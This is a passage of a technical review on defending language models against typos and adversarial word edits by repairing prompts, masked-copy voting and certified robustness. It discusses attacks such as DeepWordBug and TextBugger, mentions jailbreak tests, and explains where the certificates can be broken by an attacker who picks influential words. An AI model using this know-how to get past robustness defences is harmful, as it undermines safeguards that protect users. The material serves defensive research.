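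Word swaps are harder to repair than typos because the new words are spelled correctly. A model can recognize "clahsify" as a misspelling and infer the intended word from its letters, but nothing in "Estimating the emotion" shows that the original was "Evaluate the sentiment", so the model has to guess. Agrawal and colleagues also found that word swaps moved instructions further from their original meaning than character edits did. Representation alignment, which doesn't have to recover the original words, did better than untrained repair on word swaps.

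Repeating the repair pass with the untrained model improved the average by only 2.6 percentage points, and on QNLI it made the PDR slightly worse, at 0.091 against 0.085 for a single pass. Agrawal and colleagues' main results don't include a single-pass run of the fine-tuned corrector, so they don't separate the effect of training from that of repetition. The small gain from repetition in the untrained model suggests that training accounts for most of the fine-tuned corrector's improvement.

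The benefit of training also depended on the model. For Llama 3, the PDR fell from 0.192 without a defence to 0.119 with repeated repair, and to 0.082 with both repeated repair and fine-tuning. Flan-T5 lost much less accuracy without a defence, and its PDR with repeated repair was 0.021 with or without fine-tuning.

These differences rest on few repaired texts. The datasets contain thousands of items, but the repair pass received only the 18 instructions. With two models, the column for character edits covers 36 cases. One failed repair with a PDR of 0.5 would raise the average by 0.014, as much as the whole gap between the fine-tuned corrector and the single repair. The QNLI figures cover 24 cases, so a PDR increase of 0.14 on one instruction would account for the apparent harm from repetition. But the reduction from 0.077 to 0.016 is too large for one or two lucky repairs to explain.

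### The effect of clean accuracy

PDR is calculated from the defended system's own clean accuracy, so it can make a defence that damages clean input look better than it is. The effect is negligible for untrained repair, which has a clean accuracy of 80.0%, against 80.1% for the undefended model. The fine-tuned corrector scored 79.1%, and that one-point loss is large enough to affect the comparison.

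Multiplying clean accuracy by (1 − PDR) gives only a rough estimate of accuracy on the corrupted instructions, because the published figures are averages over tasks and models.

| Method | Clean | Corrupted (estimate) | Improvement as published | Improvement against 80.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.1 | 70.0 | – | – |
| One repair | 80.0 | 74.2 | 41.7% | 41% |
| Repeated repair | 80.0 | 74.4 | 44.3% | 43% |
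| Fine-tuned, repeated repair | 79.1 | 75.1 | 59.2% | 50% |

The last column recalculates each improvement using the undefended model's clean accuracy as the common denominator. This reduces the fine-tuned corrector's lead over repeated repair from about 15 percentage points to about 7. The corrector's accuracy is 0.7 points higher than repeated repair's on corrupted instructions and 0.9 points lower on clean ones, so it is more accurate overall only if more than half of all instructions are corrupted. For character edits alone, the same estimate is 78.7% for a single untrained repair and 76.7% for the fine-tuned corrector, so the untrained repair is better on both clean and misspelt instructions.

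The best of these methods recovers only about half of the ten points lost to the attacks. Word swaps cause most of the remaining loss.

### Repairing the user's question

Agrawal and colleagues' repair pass had few chances to harm clean instructions, since there were only 18, all short and similar in form. Users' questions vary far more, and Wang and colleagues' 2024 "re-pass" test is closer to that variety. They took 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and added errors to the question text. A language model corrected each question, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 then answered it.

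Either ChatGPT-3.5, Mistral itself or Llama-2-7B-Chat corrected the input to Mistral. Only the pipeline in which Mistral corrected its own input was strictly self-denoising. The table shows Mistral's accuracy in per cent on questions with typos.

| Typo rate | No repair | ChatGPT-3.5 corrects | Mistral corrects | Llama 2 corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean) | 50.4 | 50.8 | 46.6 | 45.1 |
| 5.3% | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.3 | 46.2 |
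| 14.7% | 46.7 | 49.7 | 47.7 | 44.2 |
| 25.0% | 44.6 | 51.0 | 47.6 | 44.1 |
| 35.1% | 42.4 | 47.4 | 44.3 | 42.3 |

ChatGPT-3.5 recovered most of the lost accuracy and did not lower accuracy on clean questions. At a typo rate of 14.7%, it restored 3.0 of the 3.7 points lost to typos. At 25%, its score was slightly above the score for clean questions, which even a perfect repair could achieve only by chance. One point is ten questions, so a one-point difference means little.

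When Mistral corrected its own input, it recovered 0.5 to 3.0 points on questions with typos but lost 3.8 points on clean ones. At a typo rate of 14.7%, the pipeline would help overall only if almost four in five questions contained typos. Llama 2's corrections lowered scores at every typo rate.

The pattern was similar for other errors. ChatGPT-3.5 raised accuracy in all 16 combinations of error type and rate, which included errors from speech recognition, text scanning and faulty grammar. Mistral raised it in 13 of the 16, though often by less than a point. Llama 2 raised it in only one, by 0.3 points. Grammatical errors were the easiest to correct, according to Wang and colleagues, but they also reduced accuracy the least when left uncorrected. Llama 2's attempts to correct them lowered accuracy by up to five points.

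The best results therefore came from a stronger model correcting questions for a weaker one. This setup isn't very useful to a service that could have the stronger model answer the questions itself.

### Why the open models corrected poorly

Wang and colleagues attribute Llama 2's results to weak instruction-following. The model invented content and dropped parts of the question, sometimes leaving it unanswerable. One input contained an explanation that Darwin's mechanism of natural selection required long time spans, followed by a question about where he got the idea of an ancient Earth. Llama 2 corrected the explanation and omitted the question. Mistral kept the question but changed "mechanism" to "theory", which the grammar didn't require.

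Mistral also did worse after correcting clean questions (46.6%) than after correcting questions with a typo rate of 5.3% (49.3%). Wang and colleagues don't explain this. A model told to correct a question may change it even when it contains no errors. The prompts may have contributed. ChatGPT-3.5 was told to correct the instruction only if it contained an error. Mistral and Llama 2 were told that they were a chatbot that "always responds with corrected instructions", and to correct "possible errors". Comparing ChatGPT-3.5 with the other two models therefore partly compares their prompts.

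None of these prompts included worked examples. Agrawal and colleagues used examples that closely resembled the texts to be repaired, a list of protected words and a newer model, Llama 3. Any of these could explain why their repair pass left clean text almost unharmed and Wang and colleagues' pass did not. The kind of text could also explain it, because a model can reconstruct the standard wording of an instruction such as "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text" from the gist, whereas an exam question depends on names, quantities and technical terms.

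### When the model does something other than correct

*Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used language models to correct speech-recognition transcripts. A plain prompt that asked only for the corrected text produced several kinds of mechanical failure unrelated to spelling. The right-hand column shows what each would mean for a two-pass pipeline.

| Failure | Fang and colleagues' example | What the answer pass would receive |
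|---|---|---|
| Responding to the text | "where is the nist hotel" becomes an apology for being unable to answer | No question |
| Adding a comment | "This answer is:" appears before the text | The question with a stray phrase |
| Continuing the text | The model adds an invented quotation | The question with false content |
| Returning nothing | The output is blank | Nothing |
| Repeating | "to two guests" becomes a long run of "two" | A question with its ending missing |

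The hotel example is the most relevant to chatbots. The text to be corrected is itself a request, so the model receives two instructions and may follow the request instead of correcting it. This mistake is much more likely with a user's question than with a line from an audiobook. Worked examples that pair a question with its corrected version should reduce the risk.

These failures can outweigh all the useful corrections. Fang and colleagues measured the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters per 100 characters. On a collection of Chinese speech, the uncorrected transcripts had an error rate of 5.06. After DeepSeek-V2, a 2024 model, revised them with the plain prompt, the rate was 53.10. Extra characters rose from 0.12 to 38.76 per 100 and made up about 80% of the increase.

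Fang and colleagues removed most of this damage by first having the model decide whether a sentence contained an error, and keeping the original if it found none. This lowered the error rate to 8.19. Adding step-by-step correction, retries and a final check of the format and reasoning lowered it to 4.69, slightly below that of the uncorrected transcripts. The full procedure corrected 383 faulty sentences and introduced errors into 98 correct ones. The stronger GPT-4o reached 4.32 with the same procedure.

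These rates don't apply directly to typed questions, because speech transcripts contain different errors. But they suggest that mechanical failures may explain part of Llama 2's poor results in the re-pass test. A pipeline can catch blank or greatly lengthened output by checking its length.

### Small correctors and the data they need

A small corrector would reduce the compute needed for the repair pass. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.1-billion-parameter model on artificial errors, but found that it couldn't capture the meaning of the instructions or correct them accurately. They attributed this to the model's size.

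Later results suggest that size isn't the only explanation. Gunathilake, Karunarathna and colleagues (2025), in *LMSpell*, fine-tuned several models to correct spelling in nine languages. They scored the corrections with F0.5, which combines precision P, the share of the model's changes that were right, with recall R, the share of errors that it fixed:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R ÷ (0.25 × P + R)

This formula gives precision more weight because changing a correct word is worse than missing an error. That weighting also suits a repair pass that mostly receives clean text.

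The table shows F0.5 scores, out of 100, for Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka.

| Model | No training | About 5,000 sentences | About 511,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | – | 58.4 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.6 | 61.2 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.1 | 62.3 | 82.9 |

With enough data, a model a quarter the size of Wang and colleagues' corrector beat the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the untrained Llama's score from 38.6 to 49.7, still well below the score after training on 5,000 sentences. Both larger models scored about seven points higher after training on 5,000 sentences with artificial errors than after training on the original 5,000.

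The gains depended heavily on the kind of text. The best corrector, Gemma 2 9B with the full training set, scored 82.9 on the main test but only 58.3 on newspaper text, 33.6 on government documents and 31.7 on social media posts. Chatbot prompts probably resemble social media more than newspapers, so a developer would need training data from real prompts.

A high spelling score also doesn't guarantee better answers. Gunathilake and colleagues report that spelling correction raised the F1 score of a Sinhala sentiment classifier from 0.78 to 0.92. They attribute this to correcting the test set, but in their table the increase appears when they correct only the training set. Correcting the test set as well added only 0.01, so the result is weak evidence for correcting inputs when the model is used.

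*Towards Self-Robust LLMs* (2026) argues for training the answering model instead. It uses pairs of clean and noisy prompts to train the model to give matching outputs when the prompts mean the same thing and different outputs when they don't. Like representation alignment, this avoids a separate corrector, but it requires access to the model's weights.

### Tests of newer models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 had mixed results, and each differed from a plain two-pass pipeline in an important way. Lee and Lee tried a Korean grammar corrector, which lowered accuracy in several cases. A prompt that only warned the model about possible typos brought little or no reliable gain.

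Self-repair helped a small code-writing model in one study. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (September 2026) describes a system that keeps training on the problems it is solving, using both the noisy prompt and the model's own cleaned version. Without the cleaned version, the performance of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B fell by an average of 2.5% with character errors and 3.1% with word errors. Because the model trained on the repaired prompts, these drops don't measure how much a single repair before answering would help.

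Zhuo and colleagues provide the most detailed results on a newer model, Qwen3-30B from 2025. They used invisible characters to split every word into separate letters, which is far more severe than ordinary typing errors. The model rewrote and solved each problem in one response, so it still had the noisy text while solving. Without its extended reasoning mode, Qwen3-30B solved 94.1% of the clean problems and 43.4% of the noisy ones. An instruction to remove the noise raised accuracy on the noisy problems to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%. With extended reasoning, the instruction raised accuracy on the noisy problems from 57.5% to 72.8%.

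The researchers also sorted the responses without extended reasoning by the quality of the rewrite.

| Prompt | Share with a correct rewrite | Accuracy after a correct rewrite | Share with a faulty rewrite | Accuracy after a faulty rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 22.4% | 93% | 44.9% | 28% |
| Instruction | 82.2% | 76% | 17.2% | 28% |
| One worked example | 87.5% | 85% | 12.4% | 40% |

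Without an instruction, the model solved 33% of the problems it didn't rewrite, so a faulty rewrite was no better than no rewrite. It solved 93% of the problems it rewrote correctly, but this overstates the benefit of rewriting, because those problems were probably easier. When the instruction led the model to rewrite most of the problems correctly, its accuracy on the correctly rewritten ones fell to 76%.

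## Repairing many masked copies and taking a vote

A single repair works only if the model corrects the right words. SelfDenoise, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a form of randomized smoothing, which means running a model on many randomly corrupted copies of an input and taking a vote over its answers. SelfDenoise hides random words in each copy instead of looking for errors, and has the model fill the gaps before answering. The vote comes with a mathematical guarantee that, under certain conditions, nobody can change the result by changing a few words. In practice, though, the guarantee applies mainly when the model repairs nothing.

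### From masked copies to a majority label

The method has four steps:

1. The software picks a fixed share of the words at random and replaces each with a blank.
2. The model fills the blanks.
3. The same model classifies the completed text.
4. The software repeats this with new random blanks and returns the label with the most votes.

An attacker might change "superb" to "suprb" in this 20-word film review: "The plot is thin but the acting is superb and I would happily watch this film again with my family." If a blank covers "suprb", the model never receives the typo and writes another word in its place. If no blank covers it, the typo may remain in the copy.

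Unlike an ordinary repair pass, SelfDenoise adds blanks to the text before the model repairs it, and the prompt tells the model where the blanks are but doesn't mention misspellings. The method relies on the blanks covering the attacker's words in enough of the copies. It also needs a fixed set of labels to count votes for, so it suits classification better than open-ended questions.

### Why one changed word can move only some of the votes

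Suppose the software keeps 6 of the 20 words in each copy and blanks the other 14. The changed word then has a 30% chance of staying visible. We can compare the votes on the original and changed reviews by using the same blanks for both. In 70% of cases the changed word is blanked, so the two masked copies are identical and get the same label. Only the other 30% of votes can differ. If more than 80% of the copies of the original review are labeled "positive", more than 50% will still be after the change, whichever word the attacker picked and whatever replaced it.

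With two changed words, the probability that the blanks cover both is 14/20 × 13/19, or about 0.48. At least one changed word remains visible in the other 52% of copies. Even a unanimous label could lose that many votes, and with them its majority, so this simple argument can't guarantee that the label will stay the same.

In general, for n words of which the software keeps k and the attacker changes d, the largest possible shift in the vote share is

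Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A label with vote share p is safe if p − Δ > 0.5. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved this for images, where the software hides pixels instead of words. The table shows the vote share that a label needs in the 20-word example.

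| Words kept | Mask rate | One changed word | Two changed words | Three changed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 8 | 60% | over 90% | impossible | impossible |
| 6 | 70% | over 80% | impossible | impossible |
| 4 | 80% | over 70% | over 87% | impossible |
| 2 | 90% | over 60% | over 69% | over 78% |

At a mask rate of 50% or less, the changed word stays unmasked in at least half of the copies. The other copies can't form a majority on their own, so no certificate is possible.

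The proof also requires that the model fill in the blanks without access to the full text. If it also received the original wording, as in the two-step version of *Rephrase and Respond*, the changed word could influence every copy.

### The refined formula

The simple bound assumes that every copy containing the changed word voted for the winning label and will now switch. In fact some of those copies may have voted for another label already, and the winner can't lose votes it never had. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, therefore use a looser condition, which Zhang and colleagues adopt:

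p − βΔ > 0.5

Among the copies that contain a changed word, β is the share that voted for the winning label. Setting β to 1 gives Levine and Feizi's version. With 6 of 20 words kept and β at 0.75, a label with 75% of the votes now passes, since 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.3 is 0.525. The condition still can't certify anything at mask rates of 50% or less, because p − βΔ is the share of all copies that lack the changed word and voted for the winning label, which can't exceed the mask rate.

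The defender doesn't know which word the attacker will change, and β depends on that word. Zeng and colleagues therefore replace β with p, the overall vote share, after finding the two almost equal in a test on randomly chosen words, but an attacker doesn't choose at random. Suppose that every copy containing "superb" votes "positive", but only 65% of the others do. The overall share is then 75.5%, and the approximation certifies the review because 0.755 − 0.755 × 0.3 is about 0.53. But the true β for "superb" is 1, so replacing it with "dreadful" could turn every copy containing the word negative and leave "positive" with 45.5% of the votes.

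The approximation therefore fails for the most influential words, which are the ones an attacker would pick. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar approximation and acknowledges that it assumes the label is roughly independent of whether a changed word survives. Setting β to 1 removes the need for this assumption, but the guarantee then certifies fewer texts.

### Sampling error

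There are 38,760 ways to keep 6 words out of 20, and over five billion ways to keep 12 out of 40. The software can't run the model on all of them, so it estimates p from a random sample and uses a lower bound on p in the formula. Zeng and colleagues set this bound at 95% confidence.

The sample size can determine whether a text is certified. If the model labels 82% of 500 copies "positive", the lower bound is about 79%, just short of the 80% that the simple argument requires. With 5,000 copies, the same share gives a lower bound of about 81%, which is enough. With only ten copies, the lower bound is 74% even if all ten get the same label, so no text could be certified in this example.

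The guarantee applies to the vote over all possible choices of blanks. Levine and Feizi point out that a vote over a sample of those choices could give a different result, so they use a separate test that returns no label when the vote between the top two labels is too close.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The formula counts only replaced words. It no longer applies if the number of words changes, as when a typist omits a space ("issuperb"), adds one ("su perb"), or drops or repeats a word. A misspelling inside a single word counts as a replacement, however badly it garbles the word.

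The guarantee also doesn't mean the answer is right. If the model wrongly labels the original review negative, a certificate only shows that slightly altered versions get the same label. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test items whose label is both correct and certified against a given amount of change.

Being unaffected by any one word can be a fault. "Which of these drugs is safe in pregnancy?" and "Which of these drugs is unsafe in pregnancy?" differ by one word, so a system with a valid one-word certificate for either question would have to give the same answer to both. That may be acceptable for classifying a news article by topic, where many words indicate the topic, but not for a question whose answer depends on a single word.

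### Filling the blanks or deleting them

More blanks strengthen the guarantee but leave the model fewer words to work from. If the software keeps only "the", "acting", "is", "I", "watch" and "again" from the film review, the model could fill the 14 blanks to produce "It is very clear that the acting is very poor I will never watch this film again with my friends." This is fluent and keeps every remaining word in place, but it reverses the reviewer's opinion. Deleting the blanks instead gives "the acting is I watch again", which is clumsy but adds no false opinion.

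SelfDenoise therefore fills blanks at low mask rates and deletes them at high ones. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, the 2024 version of the work by Ji, Hou and colleagues, gives 60% as the switching point. The researchers tested rates in steps of ten percentage points and deleted the blanks at rates of 70% and above.

This switch largely separates the repair from the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues chose the best mask rate for each attack size, measured as a percentage of the words in the text.

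| Task | Share of words changed | Best mask rate | What happens to the blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1–4% | 20–30% | The model fills them |
| SST-2 | 5–10% | 70–90% | The software deletes them |
| AG News (sorting articles into four topics) | 1–2% | 50% | The model fills them |
| AG News | 3–10% | 70–90% | The software deletes them |

The model filled blanks only at masking rates of 50% or lower, where the guarantee can't cover even one changed word. Those rates came out best only for attacks amounting to less than one word, such as 4% of a typical SST-2 sentence (about 19 words) or 2% of a typical AG News article (about 40 words). Any valid certificate against a changed word therefore came from copies in which the software deleted the blanks instead of having the model fill them.

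Zeng and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to classify texts with the blanks left in, and their results show how much text a classifier can do without. At a mask rate of 90%, accuracy on AG News was still 91.1%, because a few words can reveal an article's topic. Accuracy fell more on SST-2, because whether a review is positive or negative often depends on one or two words. It was 92.4% at a 30% mask rate and 81.4% at 80%. At 90%, training failed and accuracy was 49.6%, about the same as guessing.

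They report certifying at least half of the AG News articles against any five changed words, and at least half of the SST-2 sentences against any two. Both figures seem to be one word too high, because the printed procedure raises the number of changed words until the test fails, then returns the number that failed instead of the last one that passed. The corrected figures would be four words for AG News and one for SST-2. The same error would explain why they report a certified radius of one word on SST-2 at a mask rate of 20%, where no certificate is possible because any given word survives in about 80% of the copies.

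*MaskPure* (2024) tested filling the blanks on AG News and used a similar procedure to calculate its certificates. Its best certificate was for two words, at a mask rate of 60%, compared with five for plain masking at 90%. Both word counts may be one too high, but the gap fits other evidence that filling blanks works poorly with the heavy masking that strong guarantees need.

### Results with Alpaca

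In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested SelfDenoise on Alpaca, an instruction-following version of Meta's first Llama model. On texts with 5% of the words changed, they report certified accuracy 11.5% higher than plain masking's on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News. These must be relative gains, because each task had 100 test items, so a difference in percentage points would be a whole number. The team followed Zeng and colleagues' certification procedure, so their figures may include the same counting error.

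At this attack size, SelfDenoise deleted the blanks, while the plain method left them in the text as special markers. The gain therefore came from removing markers that Alpaca hadn't been trained to handle, not from restoring words.

The experiments used 500 copies to certify each text. Each copy needs one model run to fill the blanks and another to classify the result, so certifying a text takes 1,000 runs, compared with two for an ordinary repair pipeline. Deleting the blanks instead of filling them eliminates the first run and halves the total.

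A separate test measured accuracy under real attacks by DeepWordBug and a similar program, TextBugger, which could change up to 10% of the words in each text. The table shows Alpaca's accuracy in per cent, with two older smoothing methods for comparison.

| Task | Defence | No attack | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | None | 89.0 | 52.0 | 45.0 |
| SST-2 | Swapping in synonyms | 85.0 | 57.0 | 54.0 |
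| SST-2 | Masking only | 84.0 | 52.5 | 48.0 |
| SST-2 | SelfDenoise | 90.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| AG News | None | 85.0 | 58.5 | 50.5 |
| AG News | Swapping in synonyms | 83.0 | 55.5 | 53.0 |
| AG News | Masking only | 82.0 | 58.0 | 53.0 |
| AG News | SelfDenoise | 84.0 | 70.0 | 66.0 |

Under DeepWordBug, SelfDenoise lowered the PDR from 0.42 to 0.28 on SST-2 and from 0.31 to 0.17 on AG News. It barely changed accuracy on clean text. The test used 200 items per task and a single run. The gains of around 12 points under DeepWordBug are too large to be just noise, but the 1.5-point lead over synonyms under TextBugger on SST-2 comes from only three sentences.

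Most of these gains must come from the step in which the model writes out the whole sentence, because masking alone hardly helped against DeepWordBug. The blanks rarely covered the attacker's words. All the smoothing methods in this test masked only 5% of the words, or one word in a 20-word review. If the attacker changed two of those 20 words, 90% of the copies still contained both. Alpaca probably corrected the surviving typos while filling the blank, since the prompt asked for natural and coherent text. If so, the test is mainly evidence for ordinary repair, and one repaired copy might have recovered much of the same accuracy.

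The vote may also have made the attacks less effective. Programs such as DeepWordBug rely on changes in the model's confidence, and a vote count reveals less about those changes than a precise score does. In Zeng and colleagues' test of plain masking on AG News, accuracy under DeepWordBug was 57.5% with voting and 45.4% with averaged scores. An attack designed for voting systems might lower SelfDenoise's accuracy more than these programs did.

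Ji and colleagues also tested the method against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety rules. The model generally refused more of them with this method than with other smoothing methods.

### Later methods

Wang, Jin and colleagues criticise SelfDenoise for never checking what the model writes in the blanks, and for the amount of computation its many runs require. Their system, CluCERT, has a language model pick out the most important words in the text. It then replaces some of these with synonyms from a dictionary and other word lists, so it doesn't need a language model to fill blanks. Finally, it groups the copies by meaning and counts votes only from the largest group.

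The CluCERT paper reports that its method produces 1,000 copies about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise. With GPT-3.5, CluCERT certified texts against an average of 1.58 changed words on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG News, compared with 1.38 and 3.08 for SelfDenoise. With Vicuna, an older open model, the DeepWordBug attack on SST-2 succeeded 31.2% of the time against CluCERT and 35.7% against SelfDenoise.

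However, the synonym step seems to undermine the guarantee. The proof requires a copy to be the same whichever word the attacker put in a replaced position, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces. If the attacker changes "superb" to "dreadful", the synonyms change too. The certificate also covers only the shortened text, although a typo in the full text could affect which words the model treats as important.

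*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to added and removed words as well as replaced ones. It deletes random words and closes the gaps. If someone adds "really" to a review, every copy in which AdaptDel deletes "really" could also have come from the original. The guarantee relies on this overlap. AdaptDel deletes a larger share of words from longer texts, which raised the average number of certified edits by more than 50% over earlier methods and lowered accuracy on unaltered text by at most two points. The tests used RoBERTa, with 1,000 shortened copies for each prediction and 4,000 for each certificate.

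Other researchers have applied the same ideas outside text classification. *RobustMask* (2025) uses random masking to protect search rankings. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) cleans up noisy pictures with diffusion models, a kind of image generator, before classifying them. The computation required is still an obstacle for large models because randomized smoothing usually needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025).

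None of these methods is a clear replacement for SelfDenoise. CluCERT scores better in its own tests, but those tests used old models, and its proof is weaker. Deletion has a sounder guarantee, but its results come from a small trained classifier, and it doesn't try to restore what the user meant to type. Its guarantees also cover fewer errors than ordinary typing can produce. *CERT-ED* (2024), the fixed-rate method that AdaptDel extends, reached a median of three certified edits on film reviews averaging 231 words. It deleted 95% of the words to do so, and accuracy fell from 93.5% to 85.6%. A review of that length would contain about 12 misspelt words at a typo rate of 5%.

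## How repair changes the question being asked

A repair pass can change the meaning of a question even when the model makes the best guess the evidence allows. The repaired text then reads well but is a different question from the one the writer meant. This happens when the model changes words that were already right (overcorrection) or replaces a typo with the wrong word.

### The noisy-channel rule

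The standard theory of spelling correction treats typing as a noisy channel. The writer intends a text c, the channel delivers x, and the corrector has to work backwards from x to c. The best guess is the candidate c that maximises

P(c) × P(x | c)

P(c), the prior, is the probability that somebody would write c. P(x | c) is the probability of typing x when c was intended. *Rewrite, Then Veto* (Fonseca Cacho, 2026) traces how the correction of scanned text moved from noisy-channel models to neural translation-style systems and then to language models. A language model doesn't calculate the two probabilities separately, but it has learned which texts are common and is prompted to expect typos during repair, so similar factors influence its output.

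Suppose someone asks, "How much does a new calender cost?" A calender is a machine that presses paper, cloth or plastic between rollers, and the person has spelled it correctly. The figures below are invented.

| Intended word | Prior | Probability of typing "calender" | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| calender | 10⁻⁹ | 0.95 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9% |
| calendar | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 91% |

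The rule picks "calendar" with about 91% confidence, and the answer pass gives the price of something to hang on a kitchen wall.

If the figures are right, 91% of the people who type this question mean "calendar", and no other policy based on the same figures would recover the intended word more often. But the rule makes the same choice every time, so everyone who asks this question about the machine gets an answer about calendars.

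More context can prevent this, because the prior applies to the whole text, not just one word. The rule would keep "calender" if the surrounding words raised its probability relative to "calendar" to about 10.5 times the value in the table. A mention of a paper mill could easily do that, but short questions provide less context.

The rule also counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Leaving a misspelt "calendar" alone probably does little harm, since models often recover from a typo within a single run. Changing a correct "calender" removes the only evidence of what the writer was asking about. With these figures, correction is better only if an altered question is less than 10.5 times as bad as a missed repair. An altered question about medicines may well be worse than that.

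### Kinds of altered question

The examples in this table are also invented. In the first three, the writer meant "unsafe", "mcg" (micrograms) and "hypotension".

| Kind | Text as typed | Possible repair | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Which of these plants are usafe for cats? | Which of these plants are safe for cats? | Asks for the opposite list |
| Quantity or unit | Is 25 mgc a normal starting dose? | Is 25 mg a normal starting dose? | Makes the dose 1,000 times larger |
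| Technical term | What should I eat for hyptension? | What should I eat for hypertension? | Turns low blood pressure into high |
| Real-word error | The council says our water is now safe. Should I boil it? | The council says our water is not safe. Should I boil it? | Reverses the council's advice, if the writer meant "now" |
| Dropped clause | Suggest a birthday cake, no nuts pls my sn is allergc | Suggest a birthday cake, please. | Loses the allergy |
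| Dialect | He be working late. When should I ring him? | He is working late. When should I ring him? | Turns a habit into something happening now |

"Usafe" is one keystroke away from both "unsafe" and "safe", so the typing evidence hardly distinguishes them. The corrector then relies on the prior, which favors "safe" because it is the more common word. The same thing happens with "mgc", which could be "mcg" with two letters swapped or "mg" with an extra one. If the question named the drug, a corrector with data on the usual dose could choose the right unit.

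"Hyptension" is a harder case because the typing evidence favors the intended word, "hypotension", which is only one letter longer, while "hypertension" is two letters longer. But people ask about high blood pressure far more often, and a large enough difference in the priors outweighs the extra missing letter. Doctors advise most people with high blood pressure to eat less salt and sometimes advise people with low blood pressure to eat more, so changing the word to "hypertension" could produce the opposite of the advice the writer needs.

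In the question about tap water, "now safe" and "not safe" are both ordinary English, and the text doesn't show which the writer meant. A corrector that keeps "now" may miss a typo, while one that changes it to "not" because of the mention of boiling may introduce an error.

The model is most likely to alter a clause when it is badly typed, because it can mistake the clause for stray text. Longer sentences are also at greater risk. In their 2023 test of GPT-3.5 as a corrector, Zhang and colleagues suggested that longer sentences allow more ways of saying the same thing, which makes the model more likely to substitute a more common wording.

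Dialect differs from the other kinds because the writer has made no mistake. In African American English, "He be working late" means that he usually works late. A corrector that applies the rules of standard English treats this as a grammatical error and changes the meaning by fixing it. Correcting older forms of a language carries a similar risk. Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, describe a contest to correct scanned newspapers and books from the 17th to the 20th century. They warn that a model that silently modernises the vocabulary alters the source, and they list a bias towards contemporary language among the possible weaknesses of language models.

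### When the errors are the subject

Some questions are about the errors themselves, so correcting the errors changes the question. The repair pass turns "Is 'recieve' spelled correctly?" into "Is 'receive' spelled correctly?", and the answer pass answers yes. If someone pastes in an email that begins "Your acount has been suspnded" and asks whether it is a scam, correcting the quotation removes the misspellings, which are two of the best clues. A programmer who asks why `pritn(total)` fails may be told that the code is correct, because the repair pass has already changed it to `print(total)`.

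Correcting the input can completely undermine CoLA, a benchmark in which a model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. For example, the right answer for the invented item "The children is playing outside" is "unacceptable". If the repair pass changes "is" to "are", the answer pass calls the sentence acceptable, which is true of the corrected sentence but wrong for the original. With a perfect grammar corrector, the pipeline would call every sentence acceptable, so it would get every ungrammatical item wrong and its accuracy would equal the share of grammatical ones.

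Agrawal and colleagues didn't run into this problem with CoLA because they repaired only the instruction and left the sentences unchanged. A chatbot can't rely on that division, since the user's instruction and the material it refers to are usually in the same message.

A prompt could ask the model to leave deliberate errors alone, but models don't always treat errors as instructed. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions that conflict with habits from training. One type asks for deliberate mistakes, such as a three-sentence answer with one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third. Another presents a faulty question without saying so, and a good response points out the fault. The table shows scores in per cent for the English versions.

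| Model | Making errors on request | Pointing out a faulty question |
|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 88.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5-high | 83.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 83.7 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.0 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 56.6 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct | 35.7 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, instruct | 14.0 | 27.0 |

The thinking version of Qwen3-235B, which reasons at length before answering, was better than the instruct version at making errors on request but much worse at pointing out faulty questions. Qwen3-30B showed the same pattern, and so did both models in Chinese. Each English score is based on only 43 or 45 questions, and newer models may do better.

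This is indirect evidence about repair, because neither type of question tests whether a model told to correct a text will leave a deliberate error unchanged. The results do show that a model's tendency to produce clean text can override an explicit instruction about errors.

A repair pass could also make matters worse. In one of the faulty questions, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the task is to find their total output over 20 days. The answer is 1520, but the options run from 1516 to 1519. If a repair pass treated "1519" as a typo and changed it to "1520", the answer pass would have no fault left to point out.

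### How often language models overcorrect

Grammar correction provides the clearest figures. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) gave three models four worked examples each and compared their edits with human corrections. BEA-2019 is mostly essays by language learners, while CWEB-G is web text with far fewer errors. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

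| Model | Edits matching the reference, BEA-2019 | Edits matching the reference, CWEB-G | Errors fixed per 100, CWEB-G | Other edits per 100 errors, CWEB-G |
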